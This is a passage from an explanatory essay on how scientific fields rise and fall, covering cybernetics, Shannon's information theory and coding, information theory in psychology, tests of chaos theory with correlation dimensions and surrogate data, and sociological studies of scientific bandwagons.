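By then the field was in difficulty. Many applications had fallen short of their promise, especially in biology and sociology. Engineers kept developing feedback control but mostly stopped calling it cybernetics after the 1950s. Peters, in another review titled *The Cybernetics Moment*, mentions that the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference invented the term "artificial intelligence" and that, according to John McCarthy, they did so partly to distinguish their work from cybernetics. The American Society for Cybernetics began only in 1964, the year Wiener died.

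### Was it absorbed?

Admirers of cybernetics often reply that it did not fail, because other fields absorbed it. We can fairly test this claim by asking what each field gained from cybernetics that it did not already have.

Control engineering got less from cybernetics than people tend to assume. Harold Black invented the negative-feedback amplifier at Bell Labs in 1927, and Harry Nyquist, also at Bell Labs, published a test for when feedback becomes unstable in 1932, long before Wiener's book. Engineers who dropped the word "cybernetics" largely kept tools their own field had developed, along with Wiener's filter, which was new.

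Cybernetics did better in neuroscience. In the 1950s Lawrence Stark treated the pupil of the eye as a feedback loop, because it narrows in bright light, which reduces the light reaching the retina. He measured the strength and delay of the pupil's response and calculated how fast the pupil should oscillate if the feedback were stronger. Then he shone a narrow beam at the edge of the pupil, so that a slight contraction cut off the light completely. The pupil oscillated at about the rate he had calculated. Cyberneticists had promised results like this, and Stark got one by carefully measuring a single loop.

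The influence of cybernetics on computing is harder to assess. *A Coming of (Information) Age Story*, David Auerbach's 2017 review of Kline in *Issues in Science and Technology*, argues that the success of deep learning has vindicated the cyberneticians against the founders of artificial intelligence, who had favored logic and symbols. The history partly supports this. Warren McCulloch, a regular at the Macy conferences, and Walter Pitts described networks of simple threshold units in 1943, and today's neural networks descend from them. But the McCulloch–Pitts units did not learn, and other people had to work out how to train them.

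The British management theorist Stafford Beer went furthest in applying cybernetics to society. He designed Project Cybersyn, a system for Salvador Allende's government to run Chile's state industries. The 1973 coup ended the project, so nobody can say how well it would have worked.

Other fields took some of cybernetics' tools, and probably a habit of looking for feedback loops, but not the claim that made it a separate science, that a single theory could cover machines, animals and societies. The view that cybernetics succeeded by being absorbed is therefore about half right.

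According to Auerbach, Kline attributes the decline of cybernetics to the deaths of its leading figures and a less sympathetic younger generation. But every field loses its founders, and most continue. Auerbach puts more weight on information theory having remained a technical framework, while the legacy of cybernetics is not tied to any particular set of equations. This explanation seems closer to the truth, but it depends on what the equations could do.

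### What Shannon proved

Shannon ignored the meaning of messages and measured only how much uncertainty they remove. If the possible messages have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

in units called bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Ashby's book includes Shannon's example of a source that produces the letters A, B, C and D with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which has an entropy of 1.75 bits per letter. A plain code needs two binary digits for each letter. If A becomes 0, B becomes 10, C becomes 110 and D becomes 111, then eight typical letters need 14 digits instead of 16, and no code that lets the receiver recover every letter can do better on average.

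A noisy channel might carry one binary digit at a time and flip each digit independently with a probability of 11%. Sending every digit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error rate to about 3.4%, but it also cuts the speed to a third. More repetition makes errors rarer and transmission slower, so with this method the error rate approaches zero only as the speed does.

Shannon proved that it doesn't. Every such channel has a capacity, which for flip probability p is

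C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

At p = 0.11 the two negative terms are about −0.35 and −0.15, so the capacity is 0.50 bit per use. Codes with long enough blocks can make errors arbitrarily rare at any rate below that, but no code can do so at a rate above it.

When 89% of the digits arrive intact, only half the information survives, because the receiver doesn't know which digits are wrong. Ashby points out that if someone cut the line and the receiver tossed coins instead, half the digits would still be right, but no information would have got through.

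A counting argument explains the 0.5. In a block of 10,000 digits, the channel flips about 1,100, and there are roughly 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ likely patterns of flips. Each codeword can therefore turn into any of about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ received strings. Only 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings exist, so a code can have about 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ codewords before their sets of likely received strings start to overlap. Choosing among that many codewords conveys 5,000 bits in 10,000 uses of the channel, or 0.5 bits per use.

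To show that codes can get close to this, Shannon chose the codewords at random. Suppose there are 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ of them, for a rate of 0.45. Fewer than one block in a thousand has more than 1,200 flips. For the other blocks, the chance that some wrong codeword also lies within 1,200 flips of the received string is below 2⁻²⁰⁰. The receiver can therefore identify the right codeword almost every time, and longer blocks make the remaining errors rarer.

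### Waiting for the codes

However, a receiver using a random code may have to compare the received string with all 2⁴⁵⁰⁰ codewords. Shannon had shown that good codes exist but had not produced one that anybody could use. Finding practical codes became the central objective of coding research for the next half century, according to *Channel Coding* (Costello and Forney, 2006).

For the first few decades, most researchers looked for codes with algebraic structure, in which any two codewords differ in as many places as possible. These codes had many successes but did not turn out to be the way to reach capacity, even on the simple channel that flips bits. On a channel with ordinary electrical noise, sending bits without a code at an error rate of one in 100,000 takes about six times the signal power of Shannon's limit.

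In 1993 Claude Berrou and colleagues presented turbo codes, which needed only about 17% more power than the limit. *Challenges and some new directions in channel coding* (2015) describes the research community as shocked. In a turbo code, two simple encoders process the same data in different orders, and two decoders exchange estimates of the data until the estimates agree. Other researchers then rediscovered codes that Robert Gallager had invented in the early 1960s, which had required far too much computation for the computers of the time. By 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues had designed a code of Gallager's type that came within 1% of the limit in simulations.

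These codes worked very well before anyone could fully prove why. *Channel polarization* (Arıkan, 2008) supplied a construction with a proof. For example, a channel that erases half the digits has capacity 0.5. Combining two uses of it in the right way creates one channel with capacity 0.25 and another with capacity 0.75. Combining copies of those gives capacities of about 0.06, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.94. The average stays at 0.5, but as the process continues, nearly all the channels become either almost useless or almost perfect. The sender puts data on the good ones and fixed digits on the bad ones. Encoding and decoding a block of N digits take a number of steps proportional to N log N.

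Arıkan recalls in *On the Origin of Polar Coding* (2015) that he first set out to improve a different quantity, the cutoff rate. His codes are now part of the 5G mobile standard, and *A Golden Decade of Polar Codes* (2023) describes how they moved from theory to use.

Engineers took 45 years to get close to Shannon's limit in practice. The theorem was useful throughout that time because they could measure how far a code fell short of the limit and know that better codes were possible. Cybernetics gave people trying to improve a company no comparable limit to measure against.

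### The bandwagon

Shannon's theory also attracted people who had little use for it. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, judged that it clarified the communication engineer's problem about as much as anything could, but that most papers on information theory up to 1950 were irrelevant to Shannon's work. In his one-page 1956 editorial "The Bandwagon", quoted by Noll in *Claude E. Shannon*, Shannon warned that the subject was "not necessarily relevant" to psychology or economics, and that it "has certainly been sold, if not oversold". He did not rule out such uses, but he thought they would require slowly forming and testing hypotheses, and that experiments would have to settle whether people behave like ideal decoders.

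Psychologists had been doing experiments, and the early results were promising. In 1952 William Hick asked people to press the key that matched whichever light came on. Each doubling of the number of lights added about the same amount to the reaction time, as if the brain processed a fixed number of bits per second. In 1956 George Miller collected studies in which listeners had to name tones by pitch. Listeners seemed to have a channel capacity of about 2.5 bits, enough to tell about six tones apart, however many tones the experimenters used.

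But the numbers varied with the task. In 1959 J. A. Leonard replaced the lights with vibrations under the fingertips, so people only had to press with the finger that felt the buzz. Reaction times then hardly rose as the number of choices went from two to eight. Miller himself saw that short-term memory has no fixed capacity in bits. People could repeat about nine binary digits, which carry 9 bits, and about five words from a list of a thousand, which carry about 50 bits. Donald Laming, who had built an elaborate information theory of reaction times in 1968, later called the idea hopeless.

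In 2003, the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce, who had attended a weekly seminar on information theory at MIT in the early 1950s, gave his account of the decline. He thought the main problem was that Shannon's messages have no internal structure. An engineer can swap their labels and nothing changes. But the things people see and hear resemble one another to different degrees, and this affects how people respond to them.

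Suppose a listener hears eight equally likely tones and confuses them in pairs, guessing at random within each pair. The listener transmits 3 − 1 = 2 bits whether they confuse neighbouring tones, which would be normal, or mix up the first tone with the fifth and the second with the sixth, which would be very strange. A psychologist wants to explain this difference, but the number of bits can't be used to distinguish the two cases. Luce also cited his own experiments on loudness and pitch, in which a person's response depended heavily on the previous trial when the two tones were close together, and hardly at all when they were far apart.

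Luce accepted Laming's further objection that capacity is a property of long coded blocks. A telephone company can encode thousands of digits together before sending any, but a person in a reaction-time experiment has to answer each light as it comes. Laming adds in *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* that psychologists had been using several different information functions, and that the right one depends on the question. Nelson writes in *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain* that it was also hard to connect uncertainty with how good or bad the possible outcomes are for the person.

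Luce's argument from structure is convincing about the experiments he discusses, but perhaps too strong when applied to information theory as a whole. Shannon also developed a branch of the theory, now called rate–distortion theory, that can treat some errors as more serious than others. A psychologist can use it to count mixing up two neighbouring tones as a smaller error than mixing up two distant ones. But the theory does not specify how serious each error is, and finding out which things seem similar to people is a large part of the psychology.

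Some of what remained in psychology was only vocabulary. Mind Hacks' *information theory and psychology* (2016) quotes a 1961 book in which Pierce called much of this work "a mere association of new terms with old and vague ideas". Xiong and Proctor's *Information Processing* (2018) is more favorable, crediting Wiener and Shannon with profoundly influencing how psychologists came to think of the mind. Both views can be right, because the "information-processing" models that took over in cognitive psychology rarely involve calculating bits.

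Information theory did better where researchers could measure both the signals and the responses. A cell with a fixed number of output levels transmits the most bits when it uses each level equally often. In 1981 Simon Laughlin recorded the range of contrasts in natural scenes and calculated the response curve that would make a cell in a fly's eye do this. The cell's actual curve was close to the calculated one.

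More recently, Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues applied a relative of rate–distortion theory to colour names. They represented each colour as a probability distribution over similar colours, which supplies the structure that Luce had found missing. They showed that the colour vocabularies of many languages are close to the best possible trade-off between simplicity and accuracy. Zaslavsky addressed Luce's argument directly in a talk, UC Irvine School of Social Sciences' *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?* (2024).

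## Which applications of chaos theory survived testing?

Cybernetics faded partly because most people who adopted it had nothing to calculate, but chaos theory came with a calculation that anyone could run. By 1983 physicists had a procedure for estimating the smallest number of variables that could produce a long series of measurements, such as a brain recording or a river's daily flow. The estimate was often small, so researchers in many fields concluded that simple laws lay behind their irregular data. Most of these conclusions did not hold up, because the procedure often gives a small number for random noise too.

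*Writing the History of Dynamical Systems and Chaos* (Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico, 2002) quotes James Gleick's 1987 bestseller, which ranked chaos with relativity and quantum mechanics as one of the three things for which people would remember twentieth-century science. Mathematicians objected that Henri Poincaré had founded the theory in the late nineteenth century. Aubin and Dahan Dalmedico find both views too simple. They argue that the theory became "chaos" in the 1970s, when researchers connected it with work on turbulence and computers became available to trace the equations' solutions.

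### Small errors that grow

A system is deterministic if its present state fixes its future. It is chaotic if, in addition, tiny differences in the starting point grow rapidly while the values themselves stay within bounds. The usual example is the logistic map,

xₙ₊₁ = a xₙ (1 − xₙ),

where x lies between 0 and 1 and a is a fixed number between 0 and 4. Biologists use it as a crude model of a population that grows when it is small and crashes when it is crowded.

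Berliner (1992), in *Statistics, Probability and Chaos*, ran the map with a = 4 from the starting values 0.31 and 0.310001. The two series look alike at first and then lose all resemblance. On average the gap doubles at every step, so a difference of one millionth grows to the size of the whole range in about 20 steps. A series that starts from 0.32 stops resembling the first after six or seven steps. Measuring the starting point ten thousand times more accurately therefore adds only about 13 steps of useful prediction.

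This property is called sensitive dependence on initial conditions. A system has it if there is some fixed distance such that every starting point has others arbitrarily close to it whose paths eventually get at least that far from its own. Berliner notes that mathematicians don't agree on a single definition of chaos, and sensitive dependence alone is not enough. For example, the rule xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ also doubles every error, but its values grow without bound. The average rate at which small errors grow is the Lyapunov exponent, and a positive exponent in a bounded deterministic system is the usual sign of chaos.

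### Feigenbaum's constant

The logistic map behaves more simply when a is smaller. Between 1 and 3, it settles at 1 − 1/a from almost every starting value. At a = 3 it starts to alternate between two values. It cycles through four values from about 3.4495, eight from 3.5441 and sixteen from 3.5644, and the doublings accumulate at about 3.5699. Chaos appears beyond that point, though some larger values of a produce regular cycles again.

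The intervals between these doublings are about 0.4495, 0.0946 and 0.0203, so each is between four and five times as long as the next. In the 1970s the physicist Mitchell Feigenbaum found that this ratio approaches 4.669 for any smooth rule whose graph has a single rounded hump like the logistic map's. A physicist could therefore look for 4.669 in a real system without knowing its equations.

Albert Libchaber and colleagues in Paris tested Feigenbaum's prediction in liquids heated from below. In a small cell, the warm liquid rises and forms a few steady rolls. With more heating the rolls begin to wobble, and with still more the wobble takes two swings to repeat itself, then four, then eight. Feigenbaum predicted that the extra heating needed for each new doubling would shrink by a factor approaching 4.669. In 1982 Libchaber's group reported four doublings in mercury and a ratio of 4.4, give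 or take 0.1. This is a little low, but the first few doublings only approach the predicted limit. Nothing in the older theory of fluids suggested a ratio near this, so the experiment could easily have contradicted him.

### Measuring a dimension

Outside the laboratory, researchers could rarely adjust a parameter and watch for period doublings. They had a single series of measurements and wanted to know whether a few variables could account for it.

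If we plot each state of a system as a point, with one axis per variable, the points eventually settle onto a set called the attractor. The attractor is a single point (dimension 0) for a system at rest and a loop (dimension 1) for one that repeats a cycle. A chaotic attractor is usually folded into infinitely many layers, which gives it a dimension that isn't a whole number. A system with an attractor of dimension 2.1 would need only three variables to describe it, however irregular its behaviour looked.

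To find this dimension from one measured quantity, researchers first rebuild the space of states by using the quantity's past values as the missing axes. With three axes and a delay of one step, the series 3, 5, 4, 7, 6 becomes the points (3, 5, 4), (5, 4, 7) and (4, 7, 6). The Dutch mathematician Floris Takens proved that this works in principle. With more than twice as many axes as the system has dimensions, the rebuilt attractor is a stretched and bent copy of the real one, without tears or false crossings (Bradley and Kantz, 2015, *Nonlinear time-series analysis revisited*). But the theorem assumes an infinitely long, noise-free record.

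Next comes a count that Peter Grassberger and Itamar Procaccia proposed in 1983. Let C(r) be the fraction of all pairs of points that lie closer together than r. If the points lie along a line, doubling r roughly doubles the number of such pairs, and if they lie on a surface it multiplies the number by four. In general, for small r,

C(r) ∝ r^D,

where D is the correlation dimension. It is the slope of a graph of log C(r) against log r. If doubling r multiplies the number of pairs by 8.6, for example, D is about 3.1.

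Researchers then repeat the count with more and more axes. Pure noise spreads along every added axis, so its slope keeps rising. For a low-dimensional attractor the slope levels off, and many took any levelling off as proof of an attractor. Provenzale, Smith and colleagues (1992), in *Distinguishing between low-dimensional dynamics and randomness in measured time series*, point out that chaos makes the slope level off but other things can too, so levelling off alone is not proof.

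### Attractors in climate, brains and rivers

The best-known claim concerned the ice ages. Nicolis and Nicolis (1984) analysed a deep-sea core whose oxygen isotopes show roughly how much ice covered the Earth over the past million years. *Nonlinear dynamic systems in the geosciences*, a 1991 overview, gives the attractor's dimension as about 3.1. Nicolis and Nicolis concluded that a model would need at least four variables and that prediction would fail after about 30,000 years. This would have been a remarkable discovery, since the oceans, atmosphere and ice sheets have an enormous number of variables, but the record contained only a few hundred values.

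Grassberger, who had helped invent the method, replied in 1986. *Testing for nonlinearity in time series* (Theiler, Galdrikian and colleagues, 1991) reports that he showed an artificial random series could produce the same dimension. Each value in his series was a fixed fraction of the previous one plus a random amount, so the series had no attractor. Nicolis and Nicolis defended their result in *Nature* in 1987, and their 1991 overview repeats it without citing Grassberger's criticism.

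Researchers also reported attractors in brain activity. In 1985 Agnes Babloyantz and colleagues used electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record voltages on the scalp, to calculate dimensions of about 5 in light sleep and a little over 4 in deep sleep. Many similar studies followed. Schreiber's *Interdisciplinary application of nonlinear time series methods* mentions one which claimed that smoking a cigarette optimises the "dimensional complexity" of a measure of brain function.

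Hydrologists reported chaos in rainfall, river flow and lake storage. *On the quest for chaotic attractors in hydrological processes* (Koutsoyiannis, 2006) describes two decades of such studies, which used up to several thousand measurements and found attractor dimensions from about 1/2 to about 10. The lower figure should have raised doubts, because a system that changes continuously and never settles down traces a curve, which already has dimension 1.

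Koutsoyiannis argues that reasoning can rule out some of these attractors before any calculation. Suppose someone rebuilds the state of the weather from ten days of rainfall. After ten dry days, the state is always the same point, a row of ten zeros. If a deterministic rule governed these states, the eleventh day would always be dry or always be wet, but real eleventh days are sometimes dry and sometimes wet. Koutsoyiannis also tested real records of humidity, rainfall and river flow, and found no sign of chaos in any of them.

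### Why noise gives small numbers

Most natural quantities change gradually. The temperature at noon, for example, is close to the temperature a minute later. If a researcher samples such a quantity at short intervals, many of the close pairs in C(r) are close only because they are neighbours in time. These pairs lie along a short piece of curve, so they pull the slope down towards 1.

This part of the problem is easy to fix by leaving out all pairs closer in time than some generous minimum, as Schreiber recommends. A series of 2,000 values has about two million pairs, and leaving out those within 50 steps of each other removes only 5%. Many of the early studies did not leave out such pairs.

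Leaving out neighbours is not always enough. Filtered noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones, can wander so slowly that it rarely returns to earlier values. Provenzale and colleagues generated 4,000 values of such noise, a length they considered typical of natural records, and used up to eight axes. The slope levelled off at about 2.5. For some kinds of noise, if the strength of the fluctuations at frequency f is proportional to 1/f^α, with α between 1 and 3, the apparent dimension is 2/(α − 1). An α of 1.65 gives 3.1, the dimension that Nicolis and Nicolis found for the climate. This doesn't show that their core had such a spectrum, but a dimension of 3.1 is weak evidence of chaos because noise can produce it too.

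A longer record would usually reveal the noise, because the apparent dimension of noise gradually rises as more values are added. But researchers studying the ice ages can't wait for another million years of data.

Short records also set a limit of their own, which Jean-Pierre Eckmann and David Ruelle published in 1992. To read a slope reliably, we need close pairs over a decent range of r, say a factor of ten. In D dimensions, making r ten times smaller makes the number of pairs 10^D times smaller. A series of N values has about N²/2 pairs, so we run out of pairs when D reaches roughly

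D = 2 log₁₀ N.

A set of 1,000 values has half a million pairs. If the true dimension were 6, reducing r by a factor of ten would leave one pair in a million, which here is less than one pair. So 1,000 values are too few to estimate a dimension above about 6. Estimating a dimension of 10 would take at least 100,000 values, far more than the hydrologists had.

The limit does not rule out the climate attractor, since a few hundred values would allow a dimension of up to about 5. But an estimate below the limit can still be wrong, and some researchers have proposed much stricter requirements. Bradley and Kantz cite one of 42^D values, where D is the dimension, which comes to more than 100,000 values for a dimension of 3.1. Schreiber reports that Grassberger eventually considered dimension estimates unreliable above three and unnecessary below three, where the attractor's structure is already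 obvious.

### Scrambled series

Theiler and colleagues found a way to check claims of chaos without correcting every possible error in the estimate. They built artificial series that shared the ordinary properties of the real series but had no chaos, and ran the same calculation on both so that the same errors would affect both. They then checked whether the results differed.

Researchers start with a null hypothesis, an ordinary explanation that the data might contradict, usually that the series is filtered noise. They use a Fourier transform to split the series into waves of different frequencies, shift the timing of each wave at random without changing its strength, and add the waves up again. The result, called a surrogate, has the same spectrum as the original, and therefore the same tendency for neighbouring values to resemble each other, but the random shifts destroy any subtler pattern.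 In a refined version, the surrogate also contains the same values as the original in a different order, so that an unusual spread of values cannot cause a false alarm.

Suppose Q is the dimension of the real series, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the dimensions of many surrogates. The significance is

S = |Q − μ| / σ,

measured in sigmas. If the real series gives 3.0 and the surrogates give 4.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the difference is 10 sigmas, and filtered noise is not a believable explanation. If the surrogates also give 3.0, the small number means nothing. The researcher can replace the dimension with another quantity, such as the error of a forecast. This is a null model in the plainest sense, and researchers can do something similar for neural networks by scrambling a network instead of a series.

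A useful test must also be able to detect chaos when it is present. Theiler and colleagues tried theirs on a short chaotic series of 512 values, and it gave a significant result even when they added as much noise as there was signal. They then applied it to several real records and got very different results.

| Record | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Convection in a superfluid | About 15 sigmas for dimension, 40 for forecasting | Low-dimensional chaos, with a dimension of about 3.8 |
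| EEG, first electrode | No significant difference | Filtered noise is a sufficient explanation |
| EEG, second electrode | About 8 sigmas for dimension | More than filtered noise, but no low-dimensional attractor |
| Sunspot numbers | About 1 sigma for dimension, 5 for forecasting | Some nonlinear structure, with no evidence of a low dimension |

The two EEG series came from the same resting person, and each had 2,048 values recorded over less than 14 seconds. The second series clearly differed from its surrogates, but its estimated dimension kept rising with the number of axes almost as fast as theirs did. Low-dimensional chaos is only one of many possibilities that remain after rejecting filtered noise.

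Evidence for low-dimensional chaos in convection does not survive testing in every regime. *On the Applicability of Low-Dimensional Models for Convective Flow Reversals* (2017) examined flows that repeatedly switch direction and compared each time series with 39 surrogates. The surrogates reproduced the apparently low dimensions fairly well. Researchers therefore have to test each case, even in convection, where chaos theory succeeded early.

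The surrogate test can also mislead. Surrogates keep the same statistical properties throughout, so a record whose properties drift, such as an EEG of someone falling asleep, may differ from them for that reason alone. Bradley and Kantz call this the nonstationarity trap. According to *Detecting Nonlinearity in Data with Long Coherence Times*, both of the usual methods for making surrogates also have trouble imitating a signal that keeps a steady rhythm for a long time.

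### The brain recordings again

Theiler returned to studying brain signals with Paul Rapp, an early proponent of chaos in nerve signals. In *Re-examination of the evidence for low-dimensional, nonlinear structure in the human electroencephalogram*, Theiler and Rapp (1996) reanalysed recordings from healthy people that had seemed to show a low dimension. They used a version of the correlation count that is less sensitive to points close together in time, and compared the recordings with surrogates. The low dimension turned out to be an artifact of sampling the signal too fast, and filtered noise described the recordings better.

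Theiler and Rapp also tested whether the correlation dimension could help tell two conditions apart, even if it was meaningless as a count of variables. It was poor at distinguishing people at rest from people doing mental work. They left open the possibility that other measures, or several electrodes at once, would reveal more.

Researchers are still trying to improve on these tests. Choi, Chanu and Park (2026), in *Learning a quantitative criterion for distinguishing chaos from noise*, train a simple neural network to predict the next change in a series from the values up to the present. They classify the series as chaotic if the predictions account for more than half of the variation in the true changes. Artificial series separated very cleanly, with scores near 1 for chaos and below about 0.1 for noise. Real data separated less cleanly. A laser and the giant nerve fibre of a squid came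 out as chaotic, while sunspots, human heartbeat intervals and an index of North Atlantic weather came out as noise. The threshold of one half is a practical choice, and the answers treated as correct for the real data come from earlier studies. Still, the single nerve fibre, a far simpler system than the whole brain, passes when recordings from the whole brain mostly have not.

### When is chaos worth finding?

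Even a correct finding of chaos may have little scientific value. In *Where Can One Hope to Profitably Apply the Ideas of Chaos?*, Ruelle (1994) thinks that discovering Feigenbaum's period doublings in an invented computer model of a biological or economic system is probably not interesting. The model's detailed behaviour may have nothing to do with the real system's, and even if the real system has the doublings too, they may have no biological or economic significance. In the mercury experiment, by contrast, researchers observed the doublings in the liquid itself rather than in a model.

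Ruelle's question about relevance is separate from whether a series is chaotic, and a good forecast is not enough to answer either. Koutsoyiannis describes a study in which a method from chaos theory forecast the monthly flow of the Nile. The method was useful, but it worked equally well on artificial flows from a random model, so its success was not evidence that the Nile is chaotic.

Forecasting from rebuilt states sometimes isn't useful. Schreiber re-examined a textbook example, a forecast of data from the Salt Lake area that looked reasonably accurate. He tried the simplest rule he could think of, continuing the last trend, so that 10 followed by 11 gives a forecast of 12. Its errors were about half as large as the textbook forecast's. He wrote in the late 1990s that evidence for the practical superiority of chaotic methods was rather scarce.

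Bradley and Kantz are more optimistic, partly because they expect less of the methods. They think researchers have put too much emphasis on telling chaos from noise. An engineer who wants to know whether a bearing is wearing out can compare this month's numbers with last month's, whether or not either set describes an attractor. Climate researchers have also brought back the idea of dimension in a more modest form. *Dynamical proxies of North Atlantic predictability and extremes* calculates a separate dimension for each day, by comparing its map of air pressure with similar maps from other days, to find out which weather patterns are easier to predict. The method does not assume that four variables can describe the whole climate.

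### Weather and planets

The clearest practical success is in weather forecasting, where chaos theory changed what forecasters produce. In the early 1960s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz discovered that tiny rounding errors could completely change a computer weather model's output. He then measured how fast errors grow from different starting points. If an error grows eightfold in three days, for example, it has doubled once a day, and a forecaster can estimate when it will become too large for the forecast to be useful. On other days, errors in the same model may grow much more slowly.

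Since 1992 the European and American weather centres have routinely run a set of forecasts, called an ensemble, from slightly different starting points. There are too many variables to try every small change, so they pick the ones that matter. Several weather services do this with singular vectors, which are the changes to the starting point that the model will amplify most over a chosen period (Ziehmann 1999). If the forecasts stay close together despite these changes, the weather is predictable that week. Forecasters can check the method every day. When 30% of the forecasts in an ensemble predict rain, it should rain about 30% of the time, and where it doesn't, they can measure the error and correct for it.

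Chaos theory has also been applied successfully to planetary orbits. In 1989 Jacques Laskar calculated that errors in the positions of the inner planets grow about tenfold every ten million years. An error of 15 metres in the Earth's position today grows in 100 million years to 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun, so nobody can say where on its orbit the Earth will be by then. In 2009 Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau simulated the next five billion years 2,501 times, changing Mercury's starting position by less than a metre. In about 1% of the simulations, Mercury's orbit became so elongated that it could hit Venus or the Sun.

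In 1984 Jack Wisdom and colleagues predicted that Hyperion, an irregularly shaped moon of Saturn, tumbles chaotically instead of spinning steadily. A few years later, telescope observations showed its brightness varying in a way that no regular rotation could explain.

Lorenz and the astronomers started with equations they had good reason to trust, and used chaos theory to find out how far ahead those equations could predict. They were not trying to work out whether a simple law was behind a series of measurements. They never needed a small dimension, and a modern weather model has many millions of variables.

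### Animal populations

Ecologists have changed their minds about chaos more than researchers in any other field. In 1976 the biologist Robert May made the logistic map famous by showing how erratically a simple population model could behave. Ecologists then looked for chaos in real populations and epidemics, with mixed results. Theiler and colleagues cite work by Stephen Ellner showing that several non-chaotic explanations could account for measles and chickenpox records that others had called chaotic. By the end of the twentieth century, most ecologists thought chaos was rare in nature.

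The best early evidence for chaos in animal populations came from a laboratory experiment that Robert Costantino and colleagues reported in 1997. They studied flour beetles, which eat their own eggs and pupae. Their model predicted how the rates at which adults died and new adults matured would combine to produce steady numbers, cycles or chaos. When they added and removed adults to set those rates, the populations changed between these behaviours much as the model had predicted.

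The main change for wild populations came with Tanya Rogers, Bethany Johnson and Stephan Munch's *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems* (2022). They tested several methods of detecting chaos on simulated populations, where they knew the right answer, and then applied them to 172 real populations. More than 30% appeared to be chaotic, compared with fewer than 10% when they fitted the older kind of model, in which next year's numbers depend only on this year's. Ecologists had apparently missed much of the chaos by treating population size as the only variable, when predators, food and age structure also affect how a population changes.

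This is only a partial reversal, because population records are short and even a well-tested statistical method gives weaker evidence than an experiment like the one with the beetles. But the pattern across species is at least plausible. Chaos was most common in plankton and insects and least common in birds and mammals, which live longer and reproduce more slowly. Whether a population is chaotic also matters for managing fisheries and controlling pests, because forecasts of a chaotic population may be useful one year ahead but not ten.

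## How do fields decide, and how often are they wrong?

Ecologists took up chaos in the 1970s, had mostly abandoned it by 2000, and partly returned to it in 2022. A newcomer who asked the experts at those dates would have got a different answer each time. How much a field's opinion is worth as evidence depends on how the field forms it, a process sociologists have observed in some detail.

### How a bandwagon starts

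Fujimura (1988), in *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research*, describes one such change. She interviewed scientists, students and funders and observed laboratories while much of American cancer research was moving to a single idea, that cancer starts when certain normal genes turn into "oncogenes". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, listed 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of this growth may be relabelling, since the NIH only created the category in 1983, but its spending on genetic manipulation in cancer research also grew about twelvefold in the decade to 1987.

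Fujimura thinks the oncogene theory spread fast because it came with tools. In the mid-1970s, cutting, copying and reading genes took great skill. By 1982, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had published a manual of protocols. Companies sold the enzymes by mail order, and a non-profit supplier sent out probes for particular oncogenes for little more than the cost of shipping. A laboratory could take up the theory without inventing its own methods, and there was always an obvious next experiment.

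People had different reasons to join. Tumour virologists, whom critics had attacked for spending large sums on viruses with little to show for human cancer, could use oncogenes to study human cells. Molecular biologists gained entry to a rich field. The director of the National Cancer Institute found that congressmen paid attention when he told them they carried cancer genes. An immunology student changed his thesis topic after his professor said, "There's the funding, go for it." By 1984, according to Fujimura, researchers were joining mainly because so many others had.

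None of these reasons bears on whether oncogenes cause cancer. Oncogenes do cause it, and drugs such as trastuzumab (1998) and imatinib (2001) work by blocking proteins that particular oncogenes make. The researchers who joined the bandwagon were wrong mostly about their biggest hope, a common cure. So researchers' career motives for adopting a framework are only weak evidence against it.

Physicists have similar incentives. In *Fashions in Science and Technology*, Landauer (1997) complains that researchers are invited to speak at conferences only if they have enough competitors to fill a session. He also thinks chaos, fractals and self-organised criticality became popular partly because they are easy to model on a personal computer. The correlation dimension probably spread for the same reason.

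Frickel and Gross (2005) drew on many such cases in *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*. They propose that a movement is more likely to start when high-status people dislike the direction of their field. They think it is more likely to succeed if it has money and jobs, places where members regularly meet recruits, and a way of presenting its ideas that fits what the field already cares about. Frickel goes further in an interview, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (Muehlhauser, 2014). He says the belief that the best new ideas drive science is largely mistaken, and that ideas win when their champions organise support.

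Catastrophe theory counts against the stronger claim. Social scientists dropped it even though it had a Fields medallist, a centre at Warwick where students could learn it, and applications designed to appeal to almost every field. Frickel and Gross wanted to explain how movements gain prestige and some institutional stability, and catastrophe theory had both for a while. Their propositions explain less about what happens once people have tried the ideas.

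### Does early growth predict survival?

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, treated ideas as infections. Researchers start out susceptible (S), become exposed to an idea (E), publish on it (I) and eventually stop (R). If N is the total number of people, new exposures happen at a rate of

βSI/N,

where β measures how effectively active authors pass on the idea. Authors stop publishing on it at a rate γ, so each one recruits about R₀ = β/γ others when nearly everyone is still susceptible. The model closely fitted the growth of all six fields they tried: cosmological inflation, cosmic strings, prions, bird flu, carbon nanotubes and quantum computing.

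The close fit is less impressive than it looks because the model has nine adjustable numbers, including the starting sizes of the groups, and the curves show the cumulative number of authors, which cannot fall. For quantum computing, the modellers set the supply of new recruits to begin in 1990. They predicted that the field would start levelling off within five to ten years, but it kept growing as companies such as Google and IBM invested in it.

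Two of the fields, inflation and cosmic strings, form a natural experiment. They were rival explanations of how matter in the early universe began to clump, and about 15% of the authors worked on both. Both fields grew rapidly in the 1980s and 1990s. Then precise measurements of the radiation left over from the Big Bang favoured inflation, and recruitment to cosmic strings slowed. The fitted R₀ is 64 for inflation and 2.6 for strings, but both values were fitted to data that include years when the measurements were already coming in.

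Bettencourt and colleagues also found that the number of new papers each year grows as the number of new authors raised to a power α. When the number of new authors doubles, the number of papers rises about 2.6 times in quantum computing (α = 1.37) and 1.7 times in prion research (α = 0.78). They suggest that α below 1 typically signals a dying subject, but bird flu research had an α of 0.87 while it was growing fast, and cosmic string research had an α of 1.13 while the theory was losing to its rival.

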